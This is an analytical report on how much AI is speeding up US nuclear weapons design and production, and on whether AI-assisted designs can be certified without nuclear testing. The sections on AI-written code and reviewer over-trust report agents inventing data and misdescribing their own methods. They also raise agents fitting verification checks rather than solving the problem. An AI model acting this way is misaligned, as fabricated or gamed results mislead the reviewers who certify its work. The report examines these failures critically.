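NNSA and its laboratories have sped up other work without attributing the gains to AI. Los Alamos can now fly experiments on commercial rockets about every six months, compared with once every few years for traditional launches, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos conducts rocket launch to test new concepts* (2026). The November 2025 flight was the sixth since 2021, so the actual rate has been one every nine to twelve months. That is still perhaps three or four times as often as traditional launches, a gain similar to Sandia's figure for Aires Tide, and the laboratory attributes it to cheap and frequent commercial launches.

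NNSA also finished the first production unit of the B61-13 bomb almost a year early. In *NNSA Administrator Brandon Williams Remarks at SW21*, Williams (2026) explains that managers told staff to accept more programme risk and staff responded with urgency. Pressure from managers may have helped Aires Tide in the same way.

AI probably saved the Aires Tide engineers a good deal of work. Turner said that engineers could otherwise spend 99% of their time setting up and comparing designs. The percentage is surely a figure of speech, but set-up is the sort of task that the fusion agents handled well. AI helped less with getting the sites to share design files, which Turner singled out as a challenge. A faster design tool would have made that bottleneck more noticeable.

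### The factor of 20

The other number comes from a critic of the laboratories, the Los Alamos Study Group, an Albuquerque non-profit that has long lobbied on nuclear weapons policy. After Greg Mello of the group attended the Nuclear Deterrence Summit in January 2026, the group reported in *U.S. nuclear warhead agency to "go fast" to fill "deterrence gaps"* (2026) that both Los Alamos and Livermore had sped up warhead design computation by a factor of 20.

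The group doesn't attribute the speed-up to AI, though readers could easily infer that it does because the sentence appears in a paragraph about NNSA's plans to use AI throughout the design and production of warheads. What the laboratory officials said around the number would probably show whether AI caused the speed-up, but the group did not publish its audio recordings of the conference with the statement.

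Brad Wallin, who manages Livermore's nuclear weapons programme, uses the same number to describe the speed of the El Capitan supercomputer. In SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*, he says that it is "about a factor of 20 faster than the previous machine" and lets designers get through three-dimensional design iterations much more quickly. He adds that the laboratory did not buy it for AI, though it has turned out to be useful for exploring AI techniques, which is "something we're just jumping into now".

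The hardware figures are consistent with Wallin's account. El Capitan's theoretical peak is about 2.79 quintillion high-precision calculations a second, roughly 22 times the 0.125 quintillion of Sierra, the machine it replaced. A shared computer would also explain why two laboratories reported the same improvement, since Los Alamos runs weapon calculations on El Capitan too. The laboratories may also have gained a factor of 20 from AI, as surrogate models can easily save that much on a suitable problem, but that would be quite a coincidence, and Wallin's account makes it unlikely at Livermore.

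It matters whether the factor of 20 came from faster hardware or from AI. A faster computer runs the same multiphysics code and solves the same equations, so designers can trust the answers about as much as before. An AI surrogate only approximates the code, so somebody has to check its answers. If the speedup came from hardware, the next big jump depends on buying another supercomputer, and any gains from AI are still to come. In that case, crediting the factor of 20 to AI and then adding the benefit of El Capitan would count the same improvement twice.

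Computing 20 times faster may not speed up design by the same factor, because designers may use the extra speed to add detail. Halving the cell width in a three-dimensional simulation would use up nearly all of it, so the answer would be better but would take about as long as before.

People also take time between runs. In a hypothetical design iteration that lasts ten working days, four are spent waiting for simulations and six preparing the runs and studying the results. The table shows the effect of a computer 20 times faster, an AI agent that halves the preparation and study time, and both together.

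| Change | Simulation | People's work | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 days | 6 days | 10 days | |
| Faster computer | 0.2 days | 6 days | 6.2 days | 1.6 times |
| AI agent | 4 days | 3 days | 7 days | 1.4 times |
| Both | 0.2 days | 3 days | 3.2 days | 3.1 times |

In this example, the agent saves a larger share of the time once the computer is fast, because people's work then causes most of the delay. That may be the best reason to expect AI to matter more at Livermore now than it did before El Capitan. A warhead programme has many steps besides these iterations, and the Los Alamos Study Group reports that NNSA expects total design and development time to fall by a factor of two or three.

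### Other savings

The laboratories' other claims are mostly hopes or impressions. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia accelerates AI innovation for nuclear deterrence* quotes a participant at an internal meeting who said that "solutions that were taking hours can take seconds". The remark isn't a timed comparison, though it could well be true of drafting a report, which the speaker had just mentioned.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has developed a camera system that uses AI to inspect 3D-printed parts layer by layer, and a system of AI agents that install, troubleshoot and tune programs on supercomputers. It says both "could reduce" the time a job takes. The inspection system has already measured a production-scale part that was too big for a conventional CT scanner, which may be more valuable than saving time.

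The better-documented savings come from the open research described earlier, but they also need careful interpretation. The Los Alamos team that sped up its models of the forces between atoms used a new machine, Venado, as well as new software, so the software may not account for all of the speedup. Nobody timed an expert against Livermore's design agents, so the time they saved is unknown. Researchers did count the runs used by both URSA and a standard optimiser, but URSA had a head start.

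Williams said in May 2026 that NNSA would spend $600 million on AI that year, but did not estimate the savings. That spending is a little under 2% of the agency's budget request for fiscal 2027, so AI could pay for itself by saving a small share of the budget. Some of the money presumably pays for equipment and software that will last for years, so it would be unfair to expect savings to have covered all of it by now.

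### What a fair comparison would need

The laboratories could measure AI's share with one modest job, such as designing a mount that protects a sensor from heat and vibration, instead of building something as elaborate as Aires Tide four times. They could give the job to two groups of engineers with similar experience. Both groups would use El Capitan and the same printer, but only one would have the language model. Timing would start with the written requirements and stop when a part passed a test everyone had agreed on beforehand.

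One trial would not be enough, since one engineer can easily be twice as fast as another. The groups would have to do several jobs and swap tools. They would also need to record their hours at each stage, because extra checking could use up the time saved in design. That checking is necessary because URSA has invented results. Failed runs and discarded designs should count as well.

Set-up work, mostly connecting the language model to each code, should be counted separately. If a connection takes 300 staff hours and each later study saves 20, it takes 15 studies to recover the set-up time. A demonstration overstates AI's savings if it leaves out the 300 hours, but counting them all against a single project makes AI appear to save no time.

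The performance of the finished parts may be a better measure than time. Turner was at least as enthusiastic about AI's "revolutionary new designs" as about the schedule, and a group with AI might use the hours it saved to try more options. Judges could give both groups the same number of weeks and compare how well their parts performed. For a vehicle like Aires Tide, this would mean flying a conventional design beside the AI one, at the same scale and from the same balloon.

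## Could AI shorten the years it takes to field a new warhead?

AI could probably take some time off a warhead programme, but much less than the gains in computing suggest, because calculation fills only part of the schedule. The W87-1, the new warhead for land-based missiles, is a good example because the programme is a little over halfway through and government auditors have followed it closely. NNSA plans to take about 14 years from a feasibility study to the first production unit.

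### The schedule of the W87-1

The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Pentagon and NNSA, authorised the programme in September 2018, and the feasibility study restarted in January 2019, according to Exchange Monitor (2023). GAO's *Nuclear Weapon Acquisition Programs* dates the start of development to May 2023. NNSA's budget request (Department of Energy, *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*) sets out the plan for the remaining phases.

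| Phase | Work | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | Feasibility study and design options | January 2019 to summer 2021 | 2½ years |
| 6.2A | Design definition and cost study | Summer 2021 to May 2023 | 1¾ years |
| 6.3 | Development engineering | May 2023 to early 2028 | 4¾ years |
| 6.4 and 6.5 | Production engineering and first production | Early 2028 to fiscal 2033 | 5 years |

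Because the 2019 study was a restart, the 14 years leave out some earlier work.

In November 2023 the Department of Energy (2023) expected production engineering to begin in fiscal 2027 and the first unit to follow between fiscal 2030 and 2032. The first unit is now planned for fiscal 2033, which begins in October 2032. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the delay to late test flights of Sentinel, the missile that will carry the warhead, and says its own development work is on schedule.

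Finishing the first unit does not put the weapon into service. When NNSA still hoped to finish that unit by mid-2032, it planned to start full-scale production in 2033, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads*.

The estimated cost of the W87-1 has also grown. GAO reported in 2020 that NNSA's December 2018 estimates ran from $7.7 billion to $14.8 billion, depending partly on the safety and security features. By March 2024 the range was $15.2 billion to $16.3 billion. NNSA's cost-estimating office gave even odds that the cost would stay under $14.5 billion, but thought it could reach $17.1 billion on cautious assumptions. The estimate has probably changed again, since *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) cites a new cost report behind the fiscal 2027 request. NNSA wants $913 million for the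 warhead that year, up from $649 million.

### Where the years go

Choosing what to build took more than four years. In Phases 6.2 and 6.2A, officials settled the requirements, compared designs and estimated the cost. NNSA also studied whether the warhead could fly in a Navy re-entry body. AI can produce and compare more options for a study like this, but two departments still have to agree on one.

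Immature hardware then slowed the design. At a review in December 2022, the team found that some components, including cables, were behind schedule, and had to redesign several of them substantially. NNSA wants critical technologies to reach level 5 on a nine-point readiness scale before development engineering starts, which roughly means they have worked in a realistic environment. In 2021, its cost office expected only eight of the W87-1's 108 technologies to reach that level in time. By the end of fiscal 2025, more than two years into development, nearly half of the component teams had completed their baseline design reviews.

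Testing depends on the Air Force because the warhead has to fly in a new re-entry vehicle on a new missile, Sentinel. In January 2024 the Sentinel programme announced that it would cost almost 40% more than planned and take two years longer. NNSA looked for space on other rocket flights the Air Force had already planned, so that it could get at least some re-entry data.

Livermore and Sandia also changed how they will show that the warhead can survive its flight. Budil, in the volume edited by Roberts, describes how a combination of advanced simulations, other ground and flight experiments, and radiation data from the National Ignition Facility lets the team put off full-scale flight tests for several years without stopping work. This is the clearest example of computing saving time on the W87-1, although Budil does not credit AI. NNSA lists the new approach among the reasons for the larger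 budget request. The warhead also can't be fielded until its missile is ready, even if the warhead is finished first.

Certification also takes up part of the development and production phases, because the laboratories have to collect evidence about the parts the plants make as well as the design on the computer.

### Making the pits

The W87-1 needs newly made pits. The United States has not produced pits regularly since 1989, when the Rocky Flats plant near Denver closed. In October 2024, Los Alamos finished the first W87-1 pit good enough for a weapon in service, according to *Director says LANL exceeds pit production objectives* (Salem, 2026). A first production unit needs only one pit, so the rate of pit production matters more for how quickly NNSA can build later warheads. GAO still counts the new pit facilities among the significant risks to the programme.

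The public doesn't know how many pits Los Alamos has made because NNSA treats the numbers as classified. Congress required at least 10 in fiscal 2024, 20 in fiscal 2025 and 30 in fiscal 2026, The Washington Times (2025) reports. The laboratory has long planned to reach 30 a year in 2028 instead, and Webster said in January 2026 that it was ahead of that schedule, according to Exchange Monitor. The Los Alamos Study Group claimed the following month that the laboratory had produced just one pit in the previous year.

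After fiscal 2026 ended in September, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that its Plutonium Facility had completed its most productive year and had met or exceeded several milestones. The progress is probably real, because the facility had been working around the clock since the spring of 2025. But the announcement does not show that the laboratory produced 30 pits, and if the Study Group is right about the previous year, the record was easy to set.

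NNSA has meanwhile raised its targets. In a February 2026 memo, David Beck, who runs its weapons programmes, set objectives for the end of 2028. They include a sustained rate of at least 60 pits a year at Los Alamos and the ability to "enable production of 100 pits", as quoted by Exchange Monitor. Liang (2026), in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, takes the 100 to be an annual capacity. It could instead be a running total, which would be a much easier target. In April, Energy Secretary Chris Wright confirmed that pit production had "just begun" and gave goals of 100 pits within this administration and 80 a year by 2030, according to Salem's April 2026 report. In August, Salem (2026) reports, Williams spoke of 100 pits by December 2028, a month before the president's term ends.

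AI can help with some of this work. MacInnes's *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?* describes a forum at which Budil explained that Livermore's designers are reading the original build books from Rocky Flats to recover methods that nobody fully digitised. A language model could search such books quickly. But Los Alamos has also had trouble getting gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets for handling plutonium, and installing them is slow physical work. The laboratory also took resources away from equipping the production line as it tried to finish the first W87-1 pit by late 2024. The second pit plant, at Savannah River, should be complete in September 2035, about two years or more after the first W87-1 warhead, at a cost of more than $22 billion.

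### Other factories and too few people

Because every part of the W87-1 has to be newly made, a problem on almost any production line can delay the warhead. Y-12 still handles much of its uranium in a building that doesn't meet modern safety standards. The main building of the replacement plant is about six years late, and its estimated cost has risen from $4.73 billion to $7.45 billion. NNSA does not think this has significantly hurt the W87-1 so far, but warns that further delay would add risk. A new lithium plant is also about six years late.

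In November 2026 NNSA announced that it could make a specialised weapon material for the first time in 20 years (Department of Energy, *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years*, 2026). The material appears to be a uranium alloy that Y-12 needs for radiation cases. Designers had known for decades what the alloy had to do, but NNSA lacked working equipment and people who knew how to run it.

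The Kansas City plant has too much work for its space. Its designers planned for at most two production lines, but it now supports eight modernisation programmes. Eric Wollerman, who heads the company that runs it, said it delivered 277,000 components in the previous year.

Staffing is also tight. The Los Alamos Study Group reports that speakers at the January 2026 summit called the workforce the greatest remaining barrier to faster work. In March 2024, only seven federal NNSA staff managed the W87-1, with help from 17 support contractors. AI might let a small office review more documents, but it takes years to train an experienced machinist or plutonium worker.

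Wallin, Livermore's weapons chief, told SIGNAL Media that schedules are long because the country paid for excellent scientific tools during the stewardship years but invested less in production, since it had little need to make new weapons. Warhead programmes now take much longer than they did in the Cold War, when the factories were running and the laboratories regularly updated the stockpile. Cold War designers had far slower computers, so their shorter schedules are good evidence that computing power is not the main constraint today, although those designers could also test their weapons by exploding them.

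### What a faster design step can save

Suppose that a share p of the schedule becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same. The new schedule is then (1 − p) + p/s of the old one, so:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much adding processors will speed up a program when some of its steps cannot use them.

As an illustration, suppose calculation takes up 2.8 of the W87-1's 14 years (p = 0.2) and becomes 20 times faster (s = 20), the speed-up that the laboratories reportedly achieved in design computing. The total speed-up would be 1 / (0.8 + 0.01), or about 1.23, which would cut the 14 years to about 11.3.

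Nobody has published the true value of p for a warhead programme. The table shows how a 14-year schedule would change with other values.

| Share accelerated (p) | Twice as fast | 20 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.3 years | 12.7 years | 12.6 years |
| 0.2 | 12.6 years | 11.3 years | 11.2 years |
| 0.3 | 11.9 years | 10.0 years | 9.8 years |
| 0.5 | 10.5 years | 7.4 years | 7.0 years |
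| 0.7 | 9.1 years | 4.7 years | 4.2 years |

With p at 0.2, doubling the speed of calculation gives half of the possible time saving. Going from 20 times as fast to instant saves less than two more months. A better model therefore does little to shorten the schedule unless it can also do other kinds of work.

AI has to accelerate at least half of the schedule to halve it, because the rest takes as long as before even if the accelerated part takes no time. At realistic speeds, the share must be larger. It is about 53% if AI makes that work 20 times faster, 75% if three times faster, and 100% if only twice as fast.

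The phases up to the end of development engineering take about nine of the 14 years, or 64%. If AI could speed up everything in them by a factor of 20, the total would fall to about five and a half years. But as well as design calculation, those nine years include negotiating requirements, building and testing prototypes, redesigning cables, and waiting for rockets. A p of 0.5 therefore seems too high for design calculation alone, though 0.2 may be too low, particularly if p includes the engineers' analysis between runs.

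### Speeding up the rest

NNSA wants to use AI for more than calculation. In written answers to the Senate in October 2025, Beck listed materials discovery, design optimisation and advanced manufacturing as uses for AI, according to The Washington Times (2025). Wallin hopes AI can also improve the exchange of data between designers and factories. Wilden reports that Wolff, NNSA's chief information officer, has said AI already reduces routine paperwork.

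Small gains in these areas could add up. In the following invented example, AI makes calculation 20 times faster but speeds up everything else only modestly.

| Part of the schedule | Years now | Speed-up | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation and analysis | 2.8 | 20 times | 0.1 |
| Reviews, paperwork and hand-offs | 4.2 | 1.5 times | 2.8 |
| Experiments, manufacturing and waiting | 7.0 | 1.25 times | 5.6 |
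| Total | 14.0 | 1.6 times | 8.5 |

The two modest gains together save 2.8 years, slightly more than the twentyfold gain in calculation does. This is the best argument for expecting AI to make a large difference, since it doesn't depend on a spectacular advance. But the evidence is weak, because no laboratory has published a measured saving of this kind on a warhead.

AI could plausibly save time by helping staff find and assess flawed parts. A faulty commercial part delayed the first units of two weapon programmes, the B61-12 bomb and an upgrade of the W88 warhead, and added about $850 million to their combined cost. NNSA now tests electronic parts earlier in the design process. If AI helped engineers catch one such fault a year sooner, it might save more time than a much faster simulation. Budil also expects factories to keep a detailed digital record of each part as it was made, which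 inspectors could use with AI to decide whether a flawed part is still acceptable.

Using AI to discover new materials is less certain to help. A new material or production method needs its own tests, which can take longer than the search that found it, so AI could produce many more inventions without speeding up the work of getting them ready for use. The W80-4 team, for instance, has to show that its 3D-printed parts will be compatible with the rest of the warhead and last long enough, because the stockpile has never contained such parts. Los Alamos had developed a safer device for starting a weapon's detonation, but some programmes had to use older technology, partly because the laboratory ran out of time to make the new device ready.

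### Steps that run in parallel

The formula assumes that each step starts after the previous one ends, but in real programmes the steps overlap. Los Alamos, for example, made its first W87-1 pit more than three years before the planned start of production engineering. When steps overlap, the finish date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another.

In a hypothetical programme, design takes six years and preparing the factory takes nine. Both start together, and final production takes another three years, so the programme takes 12. If AI cuts design to three years, the programme still takes 12, because the factory is not ready any sooner. But if factory preparation cannot start until designers have worked for four years, the programme takes 16 years. Using AI to cut those four years to two would shorten it to 14, because factory preparation could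 start two years sooner.

Overlap can therefore make AI's contribution to the schedule smaller or larger. It is also risky because a factory that buys tools for an early version of a part may have to replace them if the design changes. An AI system that helped designers settle the shape of a part sooner would reduce this risk, even if the design phase officially lasted as long.

The critical path may also change for later warheads. The W87-1 depends on factories that NNSA is still building, but they might be finished in time for a warhead that starts development in the late 2030s. Design would then take up a larger share of that warhead's schedule, so the same AI tools would save a larger share of the total time.

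### Simpler weapons

A country can also field a new weapon sooner by choosing one that needs less work. The US completed the first production unit of the B61-13 bomb in May 2025, 13 months after Congress approved the funding, according to ASDNews' *B61-13 1st Production Unit Completed Ahead of Schedule* (2025). Lysle Serna, a manager at Sandia, attributed the speed to the bomb's similarity to the B61-12, which let the team reuse test data and assembly procedures. The 13 months do not include the years of work on the B61-12.

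This is far faster than any estimate for AI in the table, and it came from removing steps rather than speeding them up. Reuse also removes design work, which leaves less for AI to do. The W80-5, a warhead for a sea-launched cruise missile, is also based heavily on existing weapons and should need only limited testing. In early 2025, NNSA chose Livermore to design it, and the first limited deployment is due by September 2032. That is about seven and a half years, roughly half the time the W87-1 needs for its first unit.

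AI could speed up fielding most for a weapon that has a new design but few new materials and is made in small numbers. Suppose such a weapon reuses old pits, needs no new factory and takes five years, two of them for calculation, so that p is 0.4. If AI makes the calculation 20 times faster, the total falls to 3.1 years, a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

The old pits would probably be good enough. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) describes a recent study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. The study found that the plutonium in US weapons is aging slowly and that the aging does not cast doubt on how the weapons would perform today. But a new design built around an old pit still needs certification, and errors in calculation matter more when a larger share of the work relies on it.

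### NNSA's push for speed

NNSA is trying to shorten its programmes in all these ways at once. Williams told the January 2026 summit that the agency was now focused on producing weapons quickly and was no longer only a scientific steward of the stockpile. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, officials at the summit expected the time to design and develop a new weapon to fall by a factor of two to three.

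How ambitious this is depends on what "design and development" includes. If it means the nine years up to the end of Phase 6.3, the W87-1's schedule would have fallen from 14 years to between 8 and 9.5, making the whole programme 1.5 to 1.75 times faster. If it means everything up to the first unit, the programme would have taken between 4.7 and 7 years, and NNSA would have had to speed up at least half to two-thirds of the work. Current plans are slower. The W93 began its feasibility study in May 2022 and should reach its first unit in fiscal 2035, about 13 years later.

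To field new warheads faster, Congress told NNSA in the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act to set up a rapid capabilities programme to design and build prototypes. NNSA combined four existing activities in response and requested $499 million for them in fiscal 2027, up from $305 million the year before. More than half of the $305 million was one-off money from a separate law, so the regular budget would rise from $145 million to $499 million.

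NNSA is also requesting about $100 million for three future weapons. One is an air-delivered system that Liang thinks is probably a modern bomb for destroying bunkers. NNSA's new rapid capabilities team is developing the other two, and the agency wants to assess how it would produce them. Liang suggests that they may match two existing studies, one of a warhead with a new kind of re-entry vehicle and one of a future sea-based warhead. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Energy Department to Reshuffle Warhead Budgets*, the re-entry work focuses on vehicles that do not follow a simple ballistic path. The Los Alamos Study Group reports that NNSA may make some new weapons only in small numbers, to fill what officials call "deterrence gaps". These would be closer to the five-year example than to the W87-1.

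Other changes concern rules rather than technology. Under Project Velocity, the Department of Energy is reviewing about 80 of its orders on safety, construction and oversight to decide which requirements it still needs. It wants to use commercial building standards more often and replace duplicate reviews, in some cases with the help of AI. These changes could save more time than another supercomputer because they affect the part of the schedule that faster simulation doesn't shorten. At Los Alamos, for example, managers cut the time workers spend waiting to enter the Plutonium Facility by 60% by expanding its access lanes from two to five. Less administrative work has also given the facility more production time, according to Exchange Monitor's *Davis highlights productivity gains at PF-4 through reduced administrative burdens* (2026).

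Some of the time savings have drawbacks. The Los Alamos Study Group reports a fivefold increase in the maximum radiation dose Los Alamos allows its workers. Spaulding and Asplund accuse NNSA of cutting corners on safety and avoiding financial oversight. Mason, the laboratory's director, welcomes the reforms but told the summit that they would last only if the laboratories performed better while protecting workers, the public and nuclear materials. Otherwise, a later administration could bring back the old rules.

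Mark Davis, Mason's deputy for operations, also wants to remove the spare time managers build into schedules. People tend to use the time they have, but NNSA officials told GAO that some component schedules may be too optimistic because programmes base them on small-scale production of parts for testing. If a schedule is too optimistic, removing its spare time would only make the delay look worse.

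Most of the new money in NNSA's fiscal 2027 budget request is for factories, materials and equipment, which shows that the agency sees production as the bigger problem. It wants about $3.5 billion more for modernising production, a 65% increase, and $44 million more for advanced simulation and computing, a 5% increase. The comparison understates NNSA's interest in computing because the agency pays for some AI work from other accounts and has already bought El Capitan.

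Beck's memo sets an early test of the new approach: by the end of 2028, NNSA is to demonstrate at least two novel weapons from the rapid programme and "transition" them to the office that manages the stockpile. NNSA expects the new concepts to begin formal feasibility studies in fiscal 2027, which leaves about two years at most. The W87-1's feasibility study alone took longer than that. But the stockpile office also runs development programmes, so "transition" could mean handing over a working prototype, with most of the production engineering still to do.

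## Can an AI-assisted design be trusted without a nuclear test?

The laboratories can probably certify an AI-assisted design without a nuclear test if it stays close to a weapon that the United States tested before 1992. The case for certifying a design with no tested relative is much weaker. Past tests show how well the simulation codes match reality, but only for the designs tested, and a search program can move far from those designs unless its users constrain it.

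### How a search finds the code's mistakes

An optimiser tries many designs and keeps whichever scores best in the simulation. If the simulation overestimates how well some kind of design performs, the search moves towards that kind. This can happen even with an object as simple as a metal rod.

Suppose an engineer wants the lightest solid aluminium rod, one metre long, that can stand upright and hold 10,000 newtons, about the weight of a small car. A rod can fail by crushing or by buckling (bending suddenly to one side). The engineer's program calculates only crushing. A rod 30 millimetres thick has already held the full load in a test.

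| Thickness | Weight compared with the tested rod | Maximum load according to the program | Maximum load of a real rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (tested) | 100% | 71,000 newtons | 27,000 newtons |
| 25 mm | 69% | 49,000 newtons | 13,000 newtons |
| 20 mm | 44% | 31,000 newtons | 5,400 newtons |
| 11.3 mm | 14% | 10,000 newtons | 550 newtons |

(The figures assume a soft alloy and ends that can pivot.)

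The program is wrong about all four rods, but at 30 or 25 millimetres the error does no harm because the rod holds anyway. The test didn't reveal the error, and an engineer who made only small changes might never discover it. An optimiser that minimises weight goes straight to 11.3 millimetres, and a better optimiser would only get there sooner. A real rod of that size would buckle under about an eighteenth of the load.

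A search can also mislead designers when the code's errors are random rather than caused by missing physics. In the earlier example, a component must deliver at least 100 units of energy, with an uncertainty of 12. If every design in a large set really delivers exactly 100 units, none has any margin, but the code will overestimate some and underestimate others, with a standard deviation of 12. On average, the highest prediction will be 118 units among ten designs, 139 among 1,000, and 158 among a million.

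The winner among 1,000 would have a ratio of margin to uncertainty of 39 / 12, or about 3.2. That looks safer than the 2.5 in the earlier example, even though the design's true margin is zero. Real searches are less prone to this problem because similar designs tend to share the same errors, which leaves fewer independent chances of a large overestimate. But a laboratory that judges a design by this ratio also needs to know how many others the search tried.

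Designers can reduce the problem by having the search maximize the ratio of margin to uncertainty instead of energy, where the margin is the energy above the required minimum. Suppose the minimum is 100 units, and one design gives 130 with an uncertainty of 12 while another gives 150 with an uncertainty of 35. The second has more energy, but the search would pick the first because its ratio is 2.5 rather than 1.4. This keeps the search nearer to tested weapons, where uncertainties are smaller, but it accounts only for uncertainties that somebody has thought to include, so it would miss buckling in a rod if the engineer had not considered it.

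### Surrogates beyond their data

A surrogate model can add its own errors to those of the code it imitates, especially outside its training cases. In the 2025 Imperial College study, the best fusion capsule in one-dimensional simulations lost its fuel shell in two-dimensional ones. Livermore's MADA team reported a successful capsule that same year but did not report a final run in the full code.

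Rerunning the finalist designs with the full code can catch the surrogate model's errors. El Capitan can run 170 high-resolution problems in a day, so 50 finalists would take about seven hours. Surrogate error is therefore one of the easier problems to catch, provided that the schedule leaves time for the reruns and for further work if most of the finalists fail.

A rerun can't reveal a mistake in the full code itself, but another laboratory's code can. Livermore and Los Alamos already review each other's weapons with different codes, and a second code is particularly useful after a search. In the example with 1,000 designs, a second code with independent errors would on average estimate the winner at its true value of 100, making the overestimate obvious. But if the two codes' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would give about 119, and the design would still seem to have some margin.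 Both laboratories check their codes against the same old tests, so the codes' errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

Experiments are a better check because they don't depend on either code's assumptions. In May 2026 Williams told a Senate committee that NNSA does "more than a thousand" non-explosive tests on the stockpile every year, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Most are presumably routine component tests. A team checking a new design would learn most from an experiment in the conditions where the two laboratories' codes disagree, but even that experiment would cover only part of the explosion.

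### Mistakes in AI-written code

Los Alamos would like AI to take over much of its programming. A mistake that crashes a program wastes time, but somebody notices it, whereas a program with a wrong unit or a missing term may run normally and give a believable answer.

In the October 2026 test by Los Alamos and Nvidia, every language model made critical errors in more than half of its calculation answers. An agent that can run and correct its code should do better, but the URSA agent once responded to a data-file error by inventing the data. A reviewer who checked only that the program ran would have missed this.

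Laboratories usually verify simulation code by running it on problems with known exact answers. If an AI writes the code, the laboratory should hide some of those problems from it, because an agent that rewrites its code until every check passes may fit the checks without solving the equations properly. Even hidden problems cover only certain conditions. A routine that works for a cool metal may contain a mistake that matters only when the metal is hot, and an optimiser might find designs in which the metal gets hot.

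A second team could write the same routine independently and compare the results. This works less well if both teams use the same language model, because they may get the same mistake from it. Staff at all three weapons laboratories can use the models on Venado, so NNSA can no longer assume that the two design laboratories are independent of each other. It could ask one of them to use a different model, or to write the most important routines by hand.

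AI may also remove errors. GPT-5.6 Sol identified, without being asked, an important effect missing from a formula in its fusion task, and a model could search old weapon codes for similar errors. The laboratories have not published a count of the errors that AI has introduced or found in those codes, so it is uncertain whether AI has increased or reduced the number of errors overall.

### Confident false answers

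A wrong estimate does less damage if its stated uncertainty is realistic. The Los Alamos agent's first melting point for aluminium differed from the established toolkit's by about 13 times the agent's stated uncertainty. Suppose a weapon component had a margin six times its reported uncertainty. If the true uncertainty were 13 times the reported figure, the margin would be less than half the true uncertainty.

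An AI model's good performance on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists. Several described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, which makes it hard to certify a model for general use. A model that sets up fusion simulations well may still be bad at judging how far to trust the results.

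The laboratories can calculate uncertainty by repeating a simulation with different material data, meshes and physics approximations, instead of accepting a figure from a language model. They can also record a predicted range before each experiment and later count how many results fell inside. If only 60 of 100 results fell inside a team's 90% ranges, the team would know to widen them. This is practical for fusion shots and hydrodynamic tests. But the United States has not conducted a nuclear test since 1992, so there are no new results for complete warheads, and a team's record on small experiments may not carry over to them.

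The specialists generally considered AI in research and development less risky than AI that advises commanders, though the federation still recommends a purpose-built testing regime for all AI in nuclear systems. The ranking makes sense because designers have years to find a mistake, while an officer in a crisis may have minutes. But if designers missed a flaw, it would be in every warhead of that type.

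### Reviewers who trust the machine

All these safeguards depend on people who are willing to reject an answer. Herbert Lin, a Stanford security researcher, told Scientific American that many people wrongly think AI is "an oracle that can tell you truth". He was talking mainly about judging whether a nuclear attack is happening, but the warning also applies to weapon design, where a reviewer may have to judge a fluent report on thousands of simulations that nobody has time to examine individually.

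There is less direct evidence of over-trust than of the other errors, because the fusion and materials studies measured what the agents did, not how well people checked their work. The studies do show why checking is hard. MADA's agent described its sampling method incorrectly, in the confident language of a normal technical report. GPT-5.6 Sol's fusion report was largely right, but so dense that specialists had trouble reviewing it. URSA's software had over-trust built into it, because its automatic safety check was instructed to assume that Python programs came from a trusted source.

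The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing the people and the AI together. For example, a laboratory could plant 20 known mistakes in AI-prepared analyses. If reviewers found 15, they would probably be missing about a quarter of similar real mistakes. Reviewers could also write down their own rough estimate before seeing the AI's, which would make a large disagreement harder to dismiss. The rivalry between Livermore and Los Alamos also helps, because it gives each laboratory some incentive to find fault with the other's work. NNSA's 2028 deadline for two novel weapons leaves less time for careful review.

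### Less need to test, or more?

Better simulation could make nuclear tests less necessary. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory writes that advances in "design and assessment tools" will let it certify the W87-1 warhead without one. The laboratory doesn't mention AI, and those advances probably come mostly from better physics codes, the El Capitan supercomputer and new experiments. But AI surrogate models could help designers show more convincingly that the new warhead behaves like its tested predecessor, by letting them examine many more combinations of material flaws and manufacturing differences.

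AI could add to pressure for nuclear testing by making unusual designs easier to propose. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) reports that some analysts worry new warheads in general could "result in demands to resume explosive testing". A laboratory director who doubted such a design could ask for a test, but could also move the design closer to a tested one, add margin by making the weapon larger or heavier, or accept more uncertainty. Those alternatives would not break the testing moratorium, so the pressure would not necessarily lead to a test.

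Some supporters and some opponents of nuclear testing assume that simulation can't fully replace a test of a new design. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by non-governmental organisations, says the taboo on tests is valuable partly because it "impedes the development of new and more advanced nuclear warhead designs". Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons to stay technically ahead of Russia and China.

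Which inference is right depends on how far the design is from a tested one.

| Kind of design | Nearest tested weapon | What AI mainly adds | Likely effect on the need to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aging warhead in service | The same design | Faster study of small changes | Lower |
| Newly made version of an old design, such as the W87-1 | Its predecessor | A more thorough check of new materials and methods | Lower, if experiments confirm that the changes are small |
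| Tested nuclear parts in a new delivery vehicle | The weapon the parts came from | Faster engineering of the parts around them | Little change, though the vehicle needs flight tests |
| New nuclear parts found by a search | None close | Many candidates in conditions where nobody has checked the code | Higher |

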